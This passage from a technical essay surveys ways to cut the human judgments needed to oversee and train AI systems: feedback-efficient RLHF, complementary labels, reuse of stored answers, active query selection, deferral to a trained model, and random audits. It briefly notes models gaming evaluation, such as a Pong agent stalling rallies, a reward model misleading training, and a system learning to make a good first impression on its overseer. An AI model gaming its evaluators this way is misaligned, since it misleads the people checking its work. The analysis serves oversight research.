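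Another possible explanation is that training is a wasteful way to select a concept. At first, training on the expert's evaluations made the small model agree with the expert less, and it took thousands of examples to overcome this drop.

Checking took far more evaluations than teaching. Each rubric was based on just 10 evaluated stories or plans, but Ye and Benton chose among the candidate rubrics by comparing each one's grades with the expert's on 800 stories or 960 plans. They also collected 100 evaluations at a time to see whether training had begun to make the work worse, since such damage was hard to undo. A developer working with a human expert might likewise need only ten evaluations to explain what the expert wants, but hundreds more to find out whether the explanation worked.

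Written feedback was much more useful than scores. A grader trained only on the expert's scores for stories began to mislead the model within 200 training steps of every update, even though it started with 20,000 evaluations and got 10,000 more per update. A grader trained on the written comments without the scores recovered about 80% of the gain, starting with 3,000 evaluations and getting 1,500 more per update. This helps when evaluations take a long time, because after spending three hours on one, H can write down the reasons in a few more minutes.

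Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also reduced the number of comparisons, using a larger set of everyday tasks. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, they trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on requests for writing, code, math and so on. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it did as well as a model trained with the usual form of RLHF on 200,000 comparisons, all collected in advance on the original model's outputs.

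The new method updates both models after every 64 comparisons, in these steps:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 requests.
2. The simulated human compares two of the 16 for each request, and the reward model learns from the choices.
3. The language model trains on those pairs, and on the responses that the reward model ranks highest and lowest.
4. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 new requests and trains on the reward model's rankings alone.

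In each cycle, the human judges 128 of 2,048 responses, or one in 16. The full method also picks pairs the reward model is uncertain about. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

They also project that a million comparisons would work as well as a billion. This projection extends two curves far past the data. The experiments had 200,000 training requests, and a billion is 5,000 times as many.

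*GFRIEND* (2025) describes a way to train reward models on a small set of preferences. The method has the model reason through each example several times, then turns the results into many more graded comparisons. The reward models performed about as well as those trained on large datasets. Because the extra comparisons come from the model's own reasoning, the method should work best where the model already understands what people want.

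No people took part in the first two experiments. Asghari and colleagues simulated human choices with a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and a language model acted as the expert in the story and planning tasks. Real experts disagree with one another and change their minds, which would probably raise the number of judgments needed.

The next table applies the measured savings to the worked example, assuming H would otherwise have evaluated all 10,000 attempts in each round.

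| Evaluations | Result in the experiments | Decisions by H | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | Full gain | 500,000 | 8,300 |
| 3 times fewer | Full gain on stories | 167,000 | 2,800 |
| 10 times fewer | Full gain on plans, and a match for 200,000 comparisons | 50,000 | 830 |
| 20 times fewer | About 80% of the gain on stories | 25,000 | 420 |
| 50 times fewer | Up to 35% of the gain on stories | 10,000 | 170 |

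Developers can't combine these savings with those from a reward model, because they already depend on one. The savings also fall far short of reducing evaluations to one per 10,000 attempts. At that rate, H would evaluate one attempt per round in the worked example.

### Cheaper kinds of judgment

H can also spend less time on each judgment. The evidence that takes the least time to get is what Christiano calls side information, such as demonstrations, partial credit for promising steps, or the early effects of an action. Some of it is available for every attempt without H doing anything.

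A first impression from H can serve the same purpose. Suppose a full evaluation takes three hours, a first impression takes five minutes, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The limit that Wang and colleagues gave for predictions of human answers also applies here, so first impressions can remove up to 64% of the variance in an estimate of X's average score. About 40 full evaluations plus 1,000 first impressions would be as precise as 100 full evaluations, and would take about 200 hours instead of 300. The saving disappears if the correlation is low, or if X learns to make a good first impression.

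Some questions need more expertise than any one person has. A cardiologist may be unable to say what is wrong with a patient but quite sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such answers, called complementary labels. For a question with K possible answers, the method picks one at random and asks a specialist in that answer's field whether it is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one of the K.

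Each no says little by itself. With four equally likely answers, it provides 0.42 bits, compared with two bits for the correct answer. But together these labels are enough to measure an AI system's accuracy, A. When the system is right, it always avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it picks that answer with probability 1/(K − 1). If it avoids the ruled-out answer in a share q of cases, then

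$$A = (K - 1)q - (K - 2).$$

With four possible answers and q = 0.93, the accuracy is 79%.

To make this estimate as precise as one based on correct answers, developers need more labels by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{K - 2}{A}.$$

For four answers and 80% accuracy, the factor is 3.5. If a full diagnosis takes a panel an hour and a specialist can rule out an answer in ten minutes, the complementary labels take 35 minutes for every hour of panel time they replace. For 16 answers and 20% accuracy, the factor rises to 71, so complementary labels save time only if each takes less than 1/71 as long as a full diagnosis. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem with a set of Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, where the estimates from complementary labels were very unstable.

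Complementary labels can also guide training. Yin and colleagues used them to score candidates in an automated search for better ways to organize calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science questions, math problems and medical abstracts. The researchers tried two ways of scoring and reported the better one, which may somewhat overstate the results. They generated the labels from known answers, so the simulated specialists never made mistakes.

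The method needs a list of possible answers, which a transit recommendation doesn't come with, but it could still help H work out why a recommendation is bad. Yin and colleagues suggest something similar for software, where the engineers responsible for each component can say that a bug isn't in theirs. A tunneling expert could likewise rule out the tunnel estimate as the problem without having a view on the rest of the plan. Someone has to know which specialists to ask, but unlike in amplification, nobody has to split the task into subquestions.

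Developers may also have to choose between a few careful scores and many quick comparisons. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, analyze this choice for someone who wants to estimate a statistic on a fixed budget. Two AI models guess each answer for free. A person can then say which guess is closer, at a price of 1, or supply the true answer, at a price of ρ. In their model, the best plan includes some comparisons whenever

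$$\rho > \frac{\text{information gained from a true answer}}{\text{information gained from a comparison}}.$$

If H needs an hour to score a recommendation and ten minutes to compare two, ρ is 6. Comparisons are then a better use of H's time if a score is less than six times as informative as a comparison.

Dong and colleagues also prove that comparisons can't completely replace true answers if the true answers contain any information the comparisons lack. As the share of true answers approaches zero, the estimate's uncertainty grows without limit. Mixing the two gave more precise estimates for the same budget, both in simulations and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. They derived the comparisons from those ratings instead of asking people to make them.

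This result is about measuring a quantity, so it doesn't mean that training by reward needs absolute scores. X can improve by learning which of two answers is better. But if both transit designs are bad, comparing them won't reveal that. H therefore needs to score at least some recommendations to know whether X's advice is good enough to follow.

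## Reusing answers to subquestions

Splitting a large task into parts often produces the same small question many times. Estimates of the cost, the risks and the opening date of a transit line may all depend on how long one tunnel takes to dig. If software stores the answer that H and the copies of X worked out the first time, they don't have to work it out again.

### What to store

Ought's memoization reuses H's earlier decision when the same context (everything H can see) comes up again. If H once responded to "Which design costs more?" by asking about construction costs, H doesn't have to choose that subquestion again in that context. This saves one decision, but the construction costs still have to be estimated.

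Software can also store the answer to a subquestion, such as "The tunnel takes four years to dig". Reusing that answer saves all the work in the branch below the question.

Amortization means doing a lot of work once so that many later questions take little work to answer. Distillation is an example. Unlike a table of stored answers, the trained model X can also answer new questions, but it may get a question wrong even if the right answer was in its training data.

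Dynamic programming is a technique for problems whose parts overlap. The program solves each subproblem once and stores the answer in a table for reuse. Christiano and colleagues point out that the methods most like theirs, including the one behind AlphaGo Zero, amount to dynamic programming with a neural network in place of the table. Their own software kept each question and answer only long enough to train X on the pair about ten times.

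Memoization works best when H can see very little. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a question can contain pointers, labels such as #1 that stand for data H hasn't looked at. If H decides without looking, the decision is valid for anything the pointer could stand for. To find the length of list #1, H asks whether it is empty. If it is, H replies 0. Otherwise H asks for the list without its first item, asks how long that is, asks for that number plus one, and replies with the result. Those six decisions work for a list of any length, if the software can check whether a list is empty, remove an item from it, and add one to a number.

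Ought built a prototype, Affable, to test how far answers can be reused. Its developer, Derek Elkins, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. According to Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), working through two short expressions by hand was enough to automate all later ones, including those that loop forever. Unlike evaluating these expressions, though, judging a transit design doesn't follow a small, fixed set of rules.

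### The shuffling task with and without reuse

Suppose someone wants to know where each of 64 items ends up after 32 repeats of the same shuffle. If σ(x) is the position of item x after one shuffle, H splits the question using the rule

$$\sigma^{32}(x) = \sigma^{16}(\sigma^{16}(x)).$$

H then splits 16 shuffles into 8 and 8, and so on down to single shuffles, which the software looks up. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 splits per item, or 1,984 for all 64 items. With stored answers, 320 splits are enough, because H splits each different question only once, and there are five questions for each of the 64 items (where it goes after 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 shuffles).

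The saving comes mostly from overlap between items. For a single item, all 31 questions can be different, so there may be nothing to reuse. The saving also grows quickly with depth. For $2^{20}$ shuffles (about a million), the 64 items would take 67 million splits without reuse and 1,280 with it.

H makes three decisions at each split, two to choose the subquestions and one to give the final answer. Storing answers therefore reduces H's decisions from 5,952 to 960. But H follows the same halving rule every time, so if a pointer hides the item, H has to make the three decisions only once for each number of shuffles, for a total of 15.

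| What the software stores | Decisions by H for the first shuffle | Decisions for each new shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Answers | 960 | 960 |
| H's decisions, with items visible | 960 | About 640 at first |
| H's decisions, with items hidden | 15 | 0 |

A new shuffle sends the items to different places, so the old answers no longer apply, but H's rule still does. Covering every number of shuffles from 2 to 63 would take 217 stored decisions with the items hidden. In 2018, H' needed 7,000 calls to H to learn the same rule from examples. The table of stored decisions needs fewer decisions from H because the questions always have the same wording, whereas H' could in principle handle new wording.

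Christiano and colleagues also had X process the facts in each puzzle once, then answer many questions about them. This saved computation and made training about ten times faster, but it didn't reduce the number of calls to H. The closest equivalent for people is to have someone who has read a passage judge several summaries of it, as labelers did in OpenAI's book project.

### Why automating 90% of decisions is not enough

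In a 2018 talk, Ought warned that automating 90% of decisions would not make a task feasible if its tree is exponentially large, such as a tree that examines every combination of phrases in a paragraph.

If every question has b subquestions and software makes a share a of the decisions, the saving pays for only

$$\frac{\log\left(1/(1-a)\right)}{\log b}$$

extra levels. With four subquestions per question, automating 90% of decisions pays for 1.7 levels. Automating 99% pays for 3.3, and 99.9% pays for five. Past that point, H has more to do than in the original tree with no automation.

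Ought concluded that automation has to replace whole branches of the tree, as distillation does. It added that X must be able to learn this without an exponentially large amount of data.

Memoization can also handle a whole branch without H if every decision in it is a repeat. Finding the length of a list with a million items takes about a million workspaces, but H makes only the first six decisions. Human time therefore depends more on the number of different decisions than on the size of the tree. The software still has to go through every workspace, so a very large tree remains too slow to run even if H has nothing to do. Stored answers and distillation save that computation as well as H's time.

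### How often work repeats

Ought never measured how much human time memoization saves. In its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018), Ought planned to put off extensive experiments until its web app could reuse decisions automatically, but by December it was running sessions with an app that lacked this feature. The best evidence on savings from reuse comes from caches that store a language model's work so the model doesn't have to repeat it.

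People rarely phrase a request exactly the same way twice. In *KGCache* (2026), which stored background facts for two sets of benchmark questions, exact matching never found anything to reuse. Matching by meaning found something for at most 8.2% of questions. Reusing a match was up to 18 times faster than starting from scratch, but matches were so rare that the whole system became at most 1.08 times faster.

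Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested caches that match requests by meaning, using real search queries, chatbot prompts and other requests. When they allowed wrong answers for at most 1% of all queries, their method reused answers for 6.9% of searches and 25.5% of chatbot prompts, though the prompts included paraphrases written by a language model. An earlier method, vCache, reused answers for 3.5% and 16.4%. About 30% of the searches had no equivalent in the data, so no cache could have helped with them.

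The steps of a task repeat more often than the requests do. In *SemanticALLI*, Chillara, Kline and colleagues (2026) studied a marketing company's system that builds dashboards of charts. The system first turns a request into a standard description of what to calculate, then turns that description into charts. Of 500 requests, none exactly matched an earlier one, though 38.7% matched one in meaning. In the chart-building step, 83.1% of 4,841 calls were exact repeats.

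*AgenticCache* (2026) stored the next steps in plans for AI agents in simulated environments. At least 73% of lookups succeeded in the most regular environment, compared with 39–46% in a cooking environment where plans varied more.

Some newer systems store a procedure with blanks to fill in, much like H's decisions with pointers. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) turned groups of similar shopping requests into small programs. When only details such as the product and price changed, these programs handled over 97% of 10,000 artificial requests, with about 2% of the results wrong. When the verbs changed too, they handled 84%, and errors became more common. *CPU-ARC* (2026) uses a model to identify, from past conversations, which inputs could change, and within what range, without changing the reasoning. It then stores each step as a separate function.

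The next table shows how many of the 500,000 decisions in the worked example H would still have to make if those decisions repeated as often as the work in these studies.

| What the software reuses | Share reused | Decisions left for H |
|---|---|---|
| Freely worded requests, exact matches only | 0% | 500,000 |
| Searches, matched by meaning (Cui and colleagues) | 6.9% | 466,000 |
| Dashboard requests, matched by meaning (Chillara and colleagues) | 38.7% | 307,000 |
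| Steps in a standard format (Chillara and colleagues) | 83.1% | 85,000 |
| Programs for requests that differ only in details (*Generative Caching*) | 97% | 15,000 |

H's decisions could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how strictly the developers standardize the questions. Ought expected short questions and answers to make automation easier. But a rigid format may make it harder for H to say what matters about a particular transit design.

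Harder problems may offer much less to reuse. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, examined three systems in which a language model builds a library of tools while solving problems. One of them, LEGO-Prover, collects lemmas for mathematical proofs. Across five language models, successful proofs mentioned 346 of its lemmas by name, but only four of those appeared in a second proof. Most lemmas were too specialized to help with any other problem.

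LEGO-Prover still seemed to beat a simpler system with no library, partly because each attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computation. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 27.8% of problems, compared with 19.4% for the simpler system, but with equal computation it solved only 15.3%. Llama 3.1 still did better with LEGO-Prover, but it did just as well when the researchers stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems. The second system, TroVE, mostly reused trivial functions, and its advantage also tended to disappear with equal computation. The third, AgentOptimizer, did reuse its tools but was no more accurate than the baseline.

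Comparing performance at equal computation is a fair test of whether a library makes a model better at solving problems. The comparison is less decisive for amplification, where extra computation may be worthwhile if it saves an expert's time. The lack of reuse is more worrying, because a lemma that helps with only one problem saves no human decisions on the next. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models might write more general lemmas.

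### When the stored answer doesn't fit

Questions with the same wording can have different answers. The answer to "How long will the tunnel take?" depends on which of the two transit designs it refers to. The software can avoid mixing them up by storing the context with each question, but every added detail makes an exact match less likely. *Patchwork*, an earlier Ought prototype, treats two contexts as different if anything in them differs. Its developers expected budgets for further questions in each workspace to reduce reuse substantially, since the same question with a different budget would count as new. They suggested rounding budgets to the nearest power of ten or hiding them behind pointers.

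The people making the decisions can differ too. Patchwork assumes that H always responds to a given context in the same way, and Ought's version of memoization uses one person's decision in place of another's. This is fine for finding the length of a list, but if the question is whether faster trains justify a higher fare, the first person to see it decides for everyone.

Matching questions by meaning adds the risk of reusing an answer for a similar question that needs a different one. These caches turn each question into a list of numbers and measure how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. In an example from Chillara and colleagues, "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" score about 0.96 even though the two kinds of revenue have incompatible definitions. Their system rejects the match because it also checks for key terms.

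For *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon collected 20 misleading pairs like this. A cache that checked only similarity would have accepted all 20. Requiring both questions to name the same people, products and places blocked 15.

A stricter similarity threshold doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Cui and colleagues found that a fixed threshold of 0.97 produced up to ten times as many errors as their limit allowed. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because it applies to all queries, including those the cache passes on to the model. If a cache reuses answers for 6.9% of searches and gives wrong answers to 1% of all searches, about one reused answer in seven is wrong. That may be acceptable for a search engine, but probably not for a tree in which each answer depends on many others.

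Stored answers also go out of date. Mansoor and colleagues checked web pages repeatedly over a week and estimated how long half of them would take to change. The estimate was 22 days for pages about history and definitions, 15 hours for financial and other news, and three hours for live scores and prices. Many changes were cosmetic, and only about a third of those they examined affected the answer. In a test of web caches, one cache deleted answers after a fixed time set for each type of question, but 14.9% of the answers it reused still relied on pages that had changed. Estimating the risk of a change before each reuse cut this to 3.3%.

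In amplification, stored answers can go out of date even if the world stays the same, because X improves. A tunnel estimate from the second round reflects what X could do then. If the software keeps reusing it, the answers that depend on that estimate won't benefit from X's later progress on tunnels. Deleting all stored answers after each round would solve this, but then reuse would save work only within a round.

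H's stored decisions are safer in this respect. When X gives a new subanswer, the context changes, so the software finds no match and H decides again. This doesn't protect the choice of the first subquestion, which H makes before seeing any subanswers. If H split a question in the first round, the software would keep splitting it even if X could answer it directly by the fifth.

Ought suggested keeping every workspace and marking it as stale when an answer it depends on changes, so that H would revisit only the stale ones. In the full ten-level tree, a change at the bottom affects at most the ten workspaces above it, out of 1.4 million, though H has more to revisit if many branches share the answer.

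### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the software stores a wrong answer about where one item is after two shuffles. Each item's answer for 32 shuffles depends on 16 two-shuffle answers, and with reuse, different items share them. If the shuffle moves all 64 items around one long loop, the mistake affects 16 of the 64 final answers. Without reuse, a mistake in one of the 1,984 splits would affect only one final answer.

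Deleting the mistake may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied AI agents that write down rules based on their past attempts and apply them to new tasks. A faulty rule affects an agent's later attempts, and the agent may learn the same rule again from the records of those attempts, even after the original is deleted. The researchers had agents keep only the records, write new guidance for each task, and then discard it. Averaged over three sets of tasks and three models, these agents succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 49% for agents that stored rules and 41% for a standard agent without either. Their method also chose what kind of guidance to write, so discarding the rules may not explain the whole difference.

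The records can also carry errors. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared driving agents that learned from their own past attempts with agents whose stored examples had been corrected. The agents with uncorrected examples did worse from the start, and their mistakes went into memory as examples for later drives.

Distillation makes a mistake harder to find, because X stores what it has learned across its whole network and there is no single entry to delete. To correct it, developers have to train X on better answers and check that the mistake is also gone from its answers to related questions.

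Reuse also makes careful checking less work, because one check covers every use of an answer. Suppose a question comes up 50 times and people get it wrong 1% of the time. If a different person answers it each time, an average of 0.5 answers will be wrong. If the software reuses one person's answer, the average is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all 50 are wrong. Asking three people and storing the majority answer takes three decisions instead of 50. If their mistakes are independent, it also lowers the chance of storing a wrong answer to about 0.03%.

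## Choosing which cases to send to the human

Reusing answers saves H from repeating decisions. H can also skip new decisions that are easy to predict and spend the time on the rest. With active query selection, developers ask H about the cases whose answers they expect to improve the model most. With deferral, a trained model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to H. Both methods depend on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors.

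### How selection works

Suppose X has written 10,000 pairs of transit recommendations, and H has time to compare 500 pairs.

1. H compares a few random pairs, and developers train several slightly different reward models on the results.
2. Each reward model predicts H's choice for every remaining pair.
3. Software scores the pairs by how useful H's answer would be, and H compares the highest-scoring ones.
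4. Developers retrain the reward models on all the comparisons so far and return to step 2 until H's time runs out.

The simplest score is uncertainty, which favors pairs where the average prediction is close to 50%. But if H finds two designs equally good, the prediction will stay near 50% however many comparisons H makes. Disagreement between the reward models is a better sign that there is something to learn. Expected information makes this precise. If the models give probabilities $p_i$ that H will prefer the first design, with average $\bar p$, the answer is worth

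$$h(\bar p) - \text{average of } h(p_i) \text{ bits}, \quad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If two models predict 10% and 90%, H's answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which model is right, but it gives none if both predict 50%, because their predictions are the same.

Developers can also choose which person judges each case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should help most.

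### Early results

In their 2017 work on simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues asked people about the pairs of video clips on which several reward models disagreed most. When they compared this rule with random choice using simulated labels, it made the results worse on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating the value of each answer.

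The timing of the queries also mattered. When all the queries came from the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

Choosing which cases to label worked better in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. A reward model trained on such labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on final answers. The team prioritized labeling solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, this made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions uniformly.

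That rule is meant to find confident errors, which selecting uncertain cases would miss. It works because software can check the final answer. No similar check can flag a transit recommendation that is convincing but wrong.

Developers can now get many step labels without people. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a method that has a model complete a solution many times from a given step, then scores the step by how many completions reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The first method needs known answers and the second needs claims that can be written as formal mathematics, so neither replaces H's judgments about transit.

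### Selection for language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reported that double Thompson sampling achieved high performance with far fewer queries. This method draws two plausible reward models at random, finds the response that each scores highest, and asks a person to compare them.

Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to their reward model and, for each request, picked the two responses on which the networks' predictions varied most. When the task was to classify the sentiment of a comment, for example, they picked the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive" and "Positive sentiment". The method needed less than a tenth as many comparisons as standard RLHF.

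Selection accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. A version that updated the models continually but chose pairs at random also did much better than standard RLHF. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on active selection achieved gains of two to five times.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared selection with random choice while updating the model continually in both cases. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. Their selection rule took the requests on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. It won hardly any more comparisons than random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some of the sharp drops in general abilities that the weakest model sometimes showed under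 random choice.

The extra computing time would matter little if it saved hours of H's work, but here it saved no labels. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little guidance that random pairs are enough. However, they tested only one selection rule.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several rules for choosing two responses to each request from a pool written by 30 models. A language model judged each pair. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a language model directly and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

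| Pair chosen for comparison | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely to be best (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One likely to be best, one likely to be worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random for training the language model, and not significantly better for training the reward model. Double Thompson sampling tended to pick two good responses, so the model learned little about what to avoid. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the last two rules produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed 40,000 comparisons to match the full set chosen without active selection, which is a much smaller saving. Amplification by reward relies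 on a reward model, so the smaller saving is probably the better guide to how many judgments it could save.

### Letting the model decide when to ask

Deferral is the dominant way of combining human and AI labels, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026). In deferral, a model labels everything, and people review the labels it is least confident about.

The right threshold depends on what errors cost. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, a second model estimates the probability s that a language model's verdict is correct. If a human review costs r and an uncaught error costs e, trusting the verdict costs (1 − s)e on average. Provided the reviewer is always right, trust is cheaper when

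$$s > 1 - \frac{r}{e}.$$

The study set r/e at about 0.64, which would put the threshold at only 36%. But in amplification, one bad decision can spoil a whole branch of work. If a decision takes H a minute and an error wastes 100 minutes, H' should decide alone only when it is at least 99% likely to be right.

Such a rule needs good calibration, meaning that decisions with a stated confidence of 99% are right 99% of the time. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports that on a task about empathy, a model gave 78% of items a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 38% of those labels were correct. If people had reviewed only the other items, nearly half of all the items would have kept a wrong label. On most of the 18 tasks, though, more confident labels tended to be more accurate, so developers could have people check a sample and set the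 threshold from the results.

Confidence may also be uninformative in borderline cases. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared three recent language models' probabilities with five people's votes on each sentence. A higher probability generally meant that more people agreed when a model labeled a sentence as factual or as the writer's opinion, but there was no clear trend when it labeled a sentence as a mixture of the two.

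Deferral has saved work in practice. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent rechecks cases that a quick classifier is uncertain about. After deployment, human labor fell by 27%, 52% and 85% on three types of issue.

Savings in human labeling can look larger than they are if labels that people supplied before launch aren't counted. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an online retail system that decides whether an item needs a quick AI answer, longer AI reasoning or a human. Developers set the amount of human review, but the router first learns from a large labeled set. According to the paper, its comparison doesn't show an advantage when all those labels have to be newly acquired. *RLTHF* (2025) avoids some of the initial human labeling by having a language model label everything first. A reward model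 trained on those labels identifies the ones that are probably wrong, and people correct only those.

In amplification, H would also have to read what came before. Suppose H' passes on 20% of its decisions, at random, and a transcript holds five. The chance that H has to open a given transcript is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

H would make a fifth of the decisions but would have to understand two thirds of the questions. The saving is larger if the difficult decisions cluster in a few transcripts.

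H should probably decide before seeing what H' would have done. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites a study in which annotators who saw a model's label became more confident, worked no faster and tended to accept the label. The paper's design instead shows reviewers two conflicting answers, so they can't simply approve one suggestion.

### Dividing a fixed human budget

Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human answers among many tasks when a language model has already made predictions for all of them. The aim is to estimate the average human answer on each task. Let A be the variance in human answers that the predictions leave unexplained, w the importance of the task, and c the price of one answer. The total error for a given budget is lowest when the number of answers for each task is proportional to

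$$\sqrt{\frac{wA}{c}}.$$

A task with four times the unexplained variance should therefore get twice as many answers. Nobody knows A beforehand, so the method estimates it as answers arrive and sends the next query where it might reduce the error most for its price.

On simulated tasks, this matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5%. The survey left less to gain because its questions differed less in difficulty. A ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the formula gives the hardest question only about three times as many answers as the easiest. If all questions have the same importance and price, a perfect split saves a share

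$$1 - \frac{(\text{average of } \sqrt{A})^2}{\text{average of } A}$$

of the answers. For values in that range, this can't exceed 27%, whatever the mix of questions.

In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at a different problem, deciding whether 10% or 20% of a large set of items have some property. Their method can ask an AI judge, a person, or the AI judge and then a person, and it stops once the evidence is strong enough. In simulations where the AI judge was right 80% of the time and a human label cost ten times as much as an AI label, the method cost 35% less than human labels alone when the allowed error rate was 5%, and 39% less when it was 0.01%.

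The saving disappeared when human labels cost only twice as much as AI ones, because human labels alone were then just as cheap. When human labels cost 50 times as much, AI labels alone were as cheap as the combination. AI labels alone can be enough because the simulation assumes that the AI judge's error rates are known, so enough of its verdicts can settle the question. Developers can learn the error rates of H' only by having H check its decisions. Ham and colleagues extend their method to unknown error rates with a pilot sample that both the AI judge and people label. But the test answers one question about the whole set, whereas amplification needs most of the individual decisions to be right.

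### Why reported savings differ so much

| Study | Compared with | Who supplied the labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Labels collected in advance | A large reward model | Over 10 times fewer labels (1,000 times projected) |
| Melikidze and colleagues, language model | Random pairs | A language model | At least 6 times fewer |
| OpenAI's math steps, 2023 | Uniform choice | A large reward model | 2.6 times fewer |
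| *Autopilot Labeling* | People labeling the videos | People at work | 27% to 85% less labor |
| Ham and colleagues | Human labels only | Simulation | 35% to 39% lower cost |
| Ye and colleagues, survey | An equal split | Survey respondents | Up to 4.5% fewer answers |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs, chosen during training | Reward models and GPT-5 | None |

Much of the difference comes from the baseline. Asghari and colleagues compared their complete method with one that never updated its data, so their figure includes the benefit of fresh comparisons. Oh and colleagues' baseline also received fresh comparisons, so their figure excludes that benefit.

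Selection can save at most the share of queries that would go to easy cases. If 90% of random queries would teach nothing, perfect selection needs a tenth as many, but if only 20% would, it needs 80% as many. Selection therefore saves less once reuse and H' handle the easy decisions.

Noise reduces the saving because the cases the model is most uncertain about are often hard for people too. The Reddit labelers provided about 0.35 bits per comparison. On near ties, they might be right only 55% of the time and provide just 0.007 bits. A rule that favors near ties could therefore need 50 times as many comparisons from H to collect the same information.

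Simulated labelers can hide this problem. They don't get tired or misread the question, and a labeling model similar to the one in training may find the same things easy. In the 2017 experiments, human labels were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful on most robot tasks. On Atari games, they often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Neither figure measures the effect on selection itself, but both suggest discounting savings measured only with simulated labelers, including the largest figures in the table.

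### Errors the model makes confidently

Suppose H' has learned to predict that H always prefers the cheaper tunnel estimate, because that was true in every early transcript. It makes this prediction confidently even when the cheaper estimate leaves out safety work, and all its copies make the same prediction. Deferral based on uncertainty or disagreement therefore never sends the case to H.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, show what can happen when nobody corrects such errors. They trained models on reasoning problems, treating the model's most common answer to each problem as correct. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, as training reinforced wrong answers. When the researchers excluded the wrong answers from training, performance stayed stable. It still collapsed when they supplied a limited number of correct answers, either for random problems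 or for problems chosen by how the model's responses were distributed.

Wang and colleagues got better results by correcting the problems where the true answer would change the training signal most. Identifying these problems exactly requires the true answers, so they trained two small classifiers to predict which ones they are. The first estimates whether the model's most common answer is right. For answers it rates as probably wrong, the second estimates how much a correction would change the training signal. With true answers for only 20% of the problems, this method came much closer to the results of training with all of them. But it selects only from answers that the first classifier rates as probably wrong, so it could still miss a new kind of confident error.

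Asking more AI judges may not help either. Suppose 80% of labels are correct, and a judge approves 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. One approval raises the probability that a label is correct to 92%. Three independent approvals would raise it to 99%, but if the judges share the same bias, it stays at 92%. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system that mistakes shared bias for independent agreement can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They propose tracking the possibility of shared bias and, when repeated reviews stop being informative, getting a completely new label or sending the case to an arbitrator.

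Random audits are the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an error. H checks a random sample of the decisions that H' made alone. If H' is wrong at a rate of one in 1,000, the chance that n checks find no error is $0.999^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

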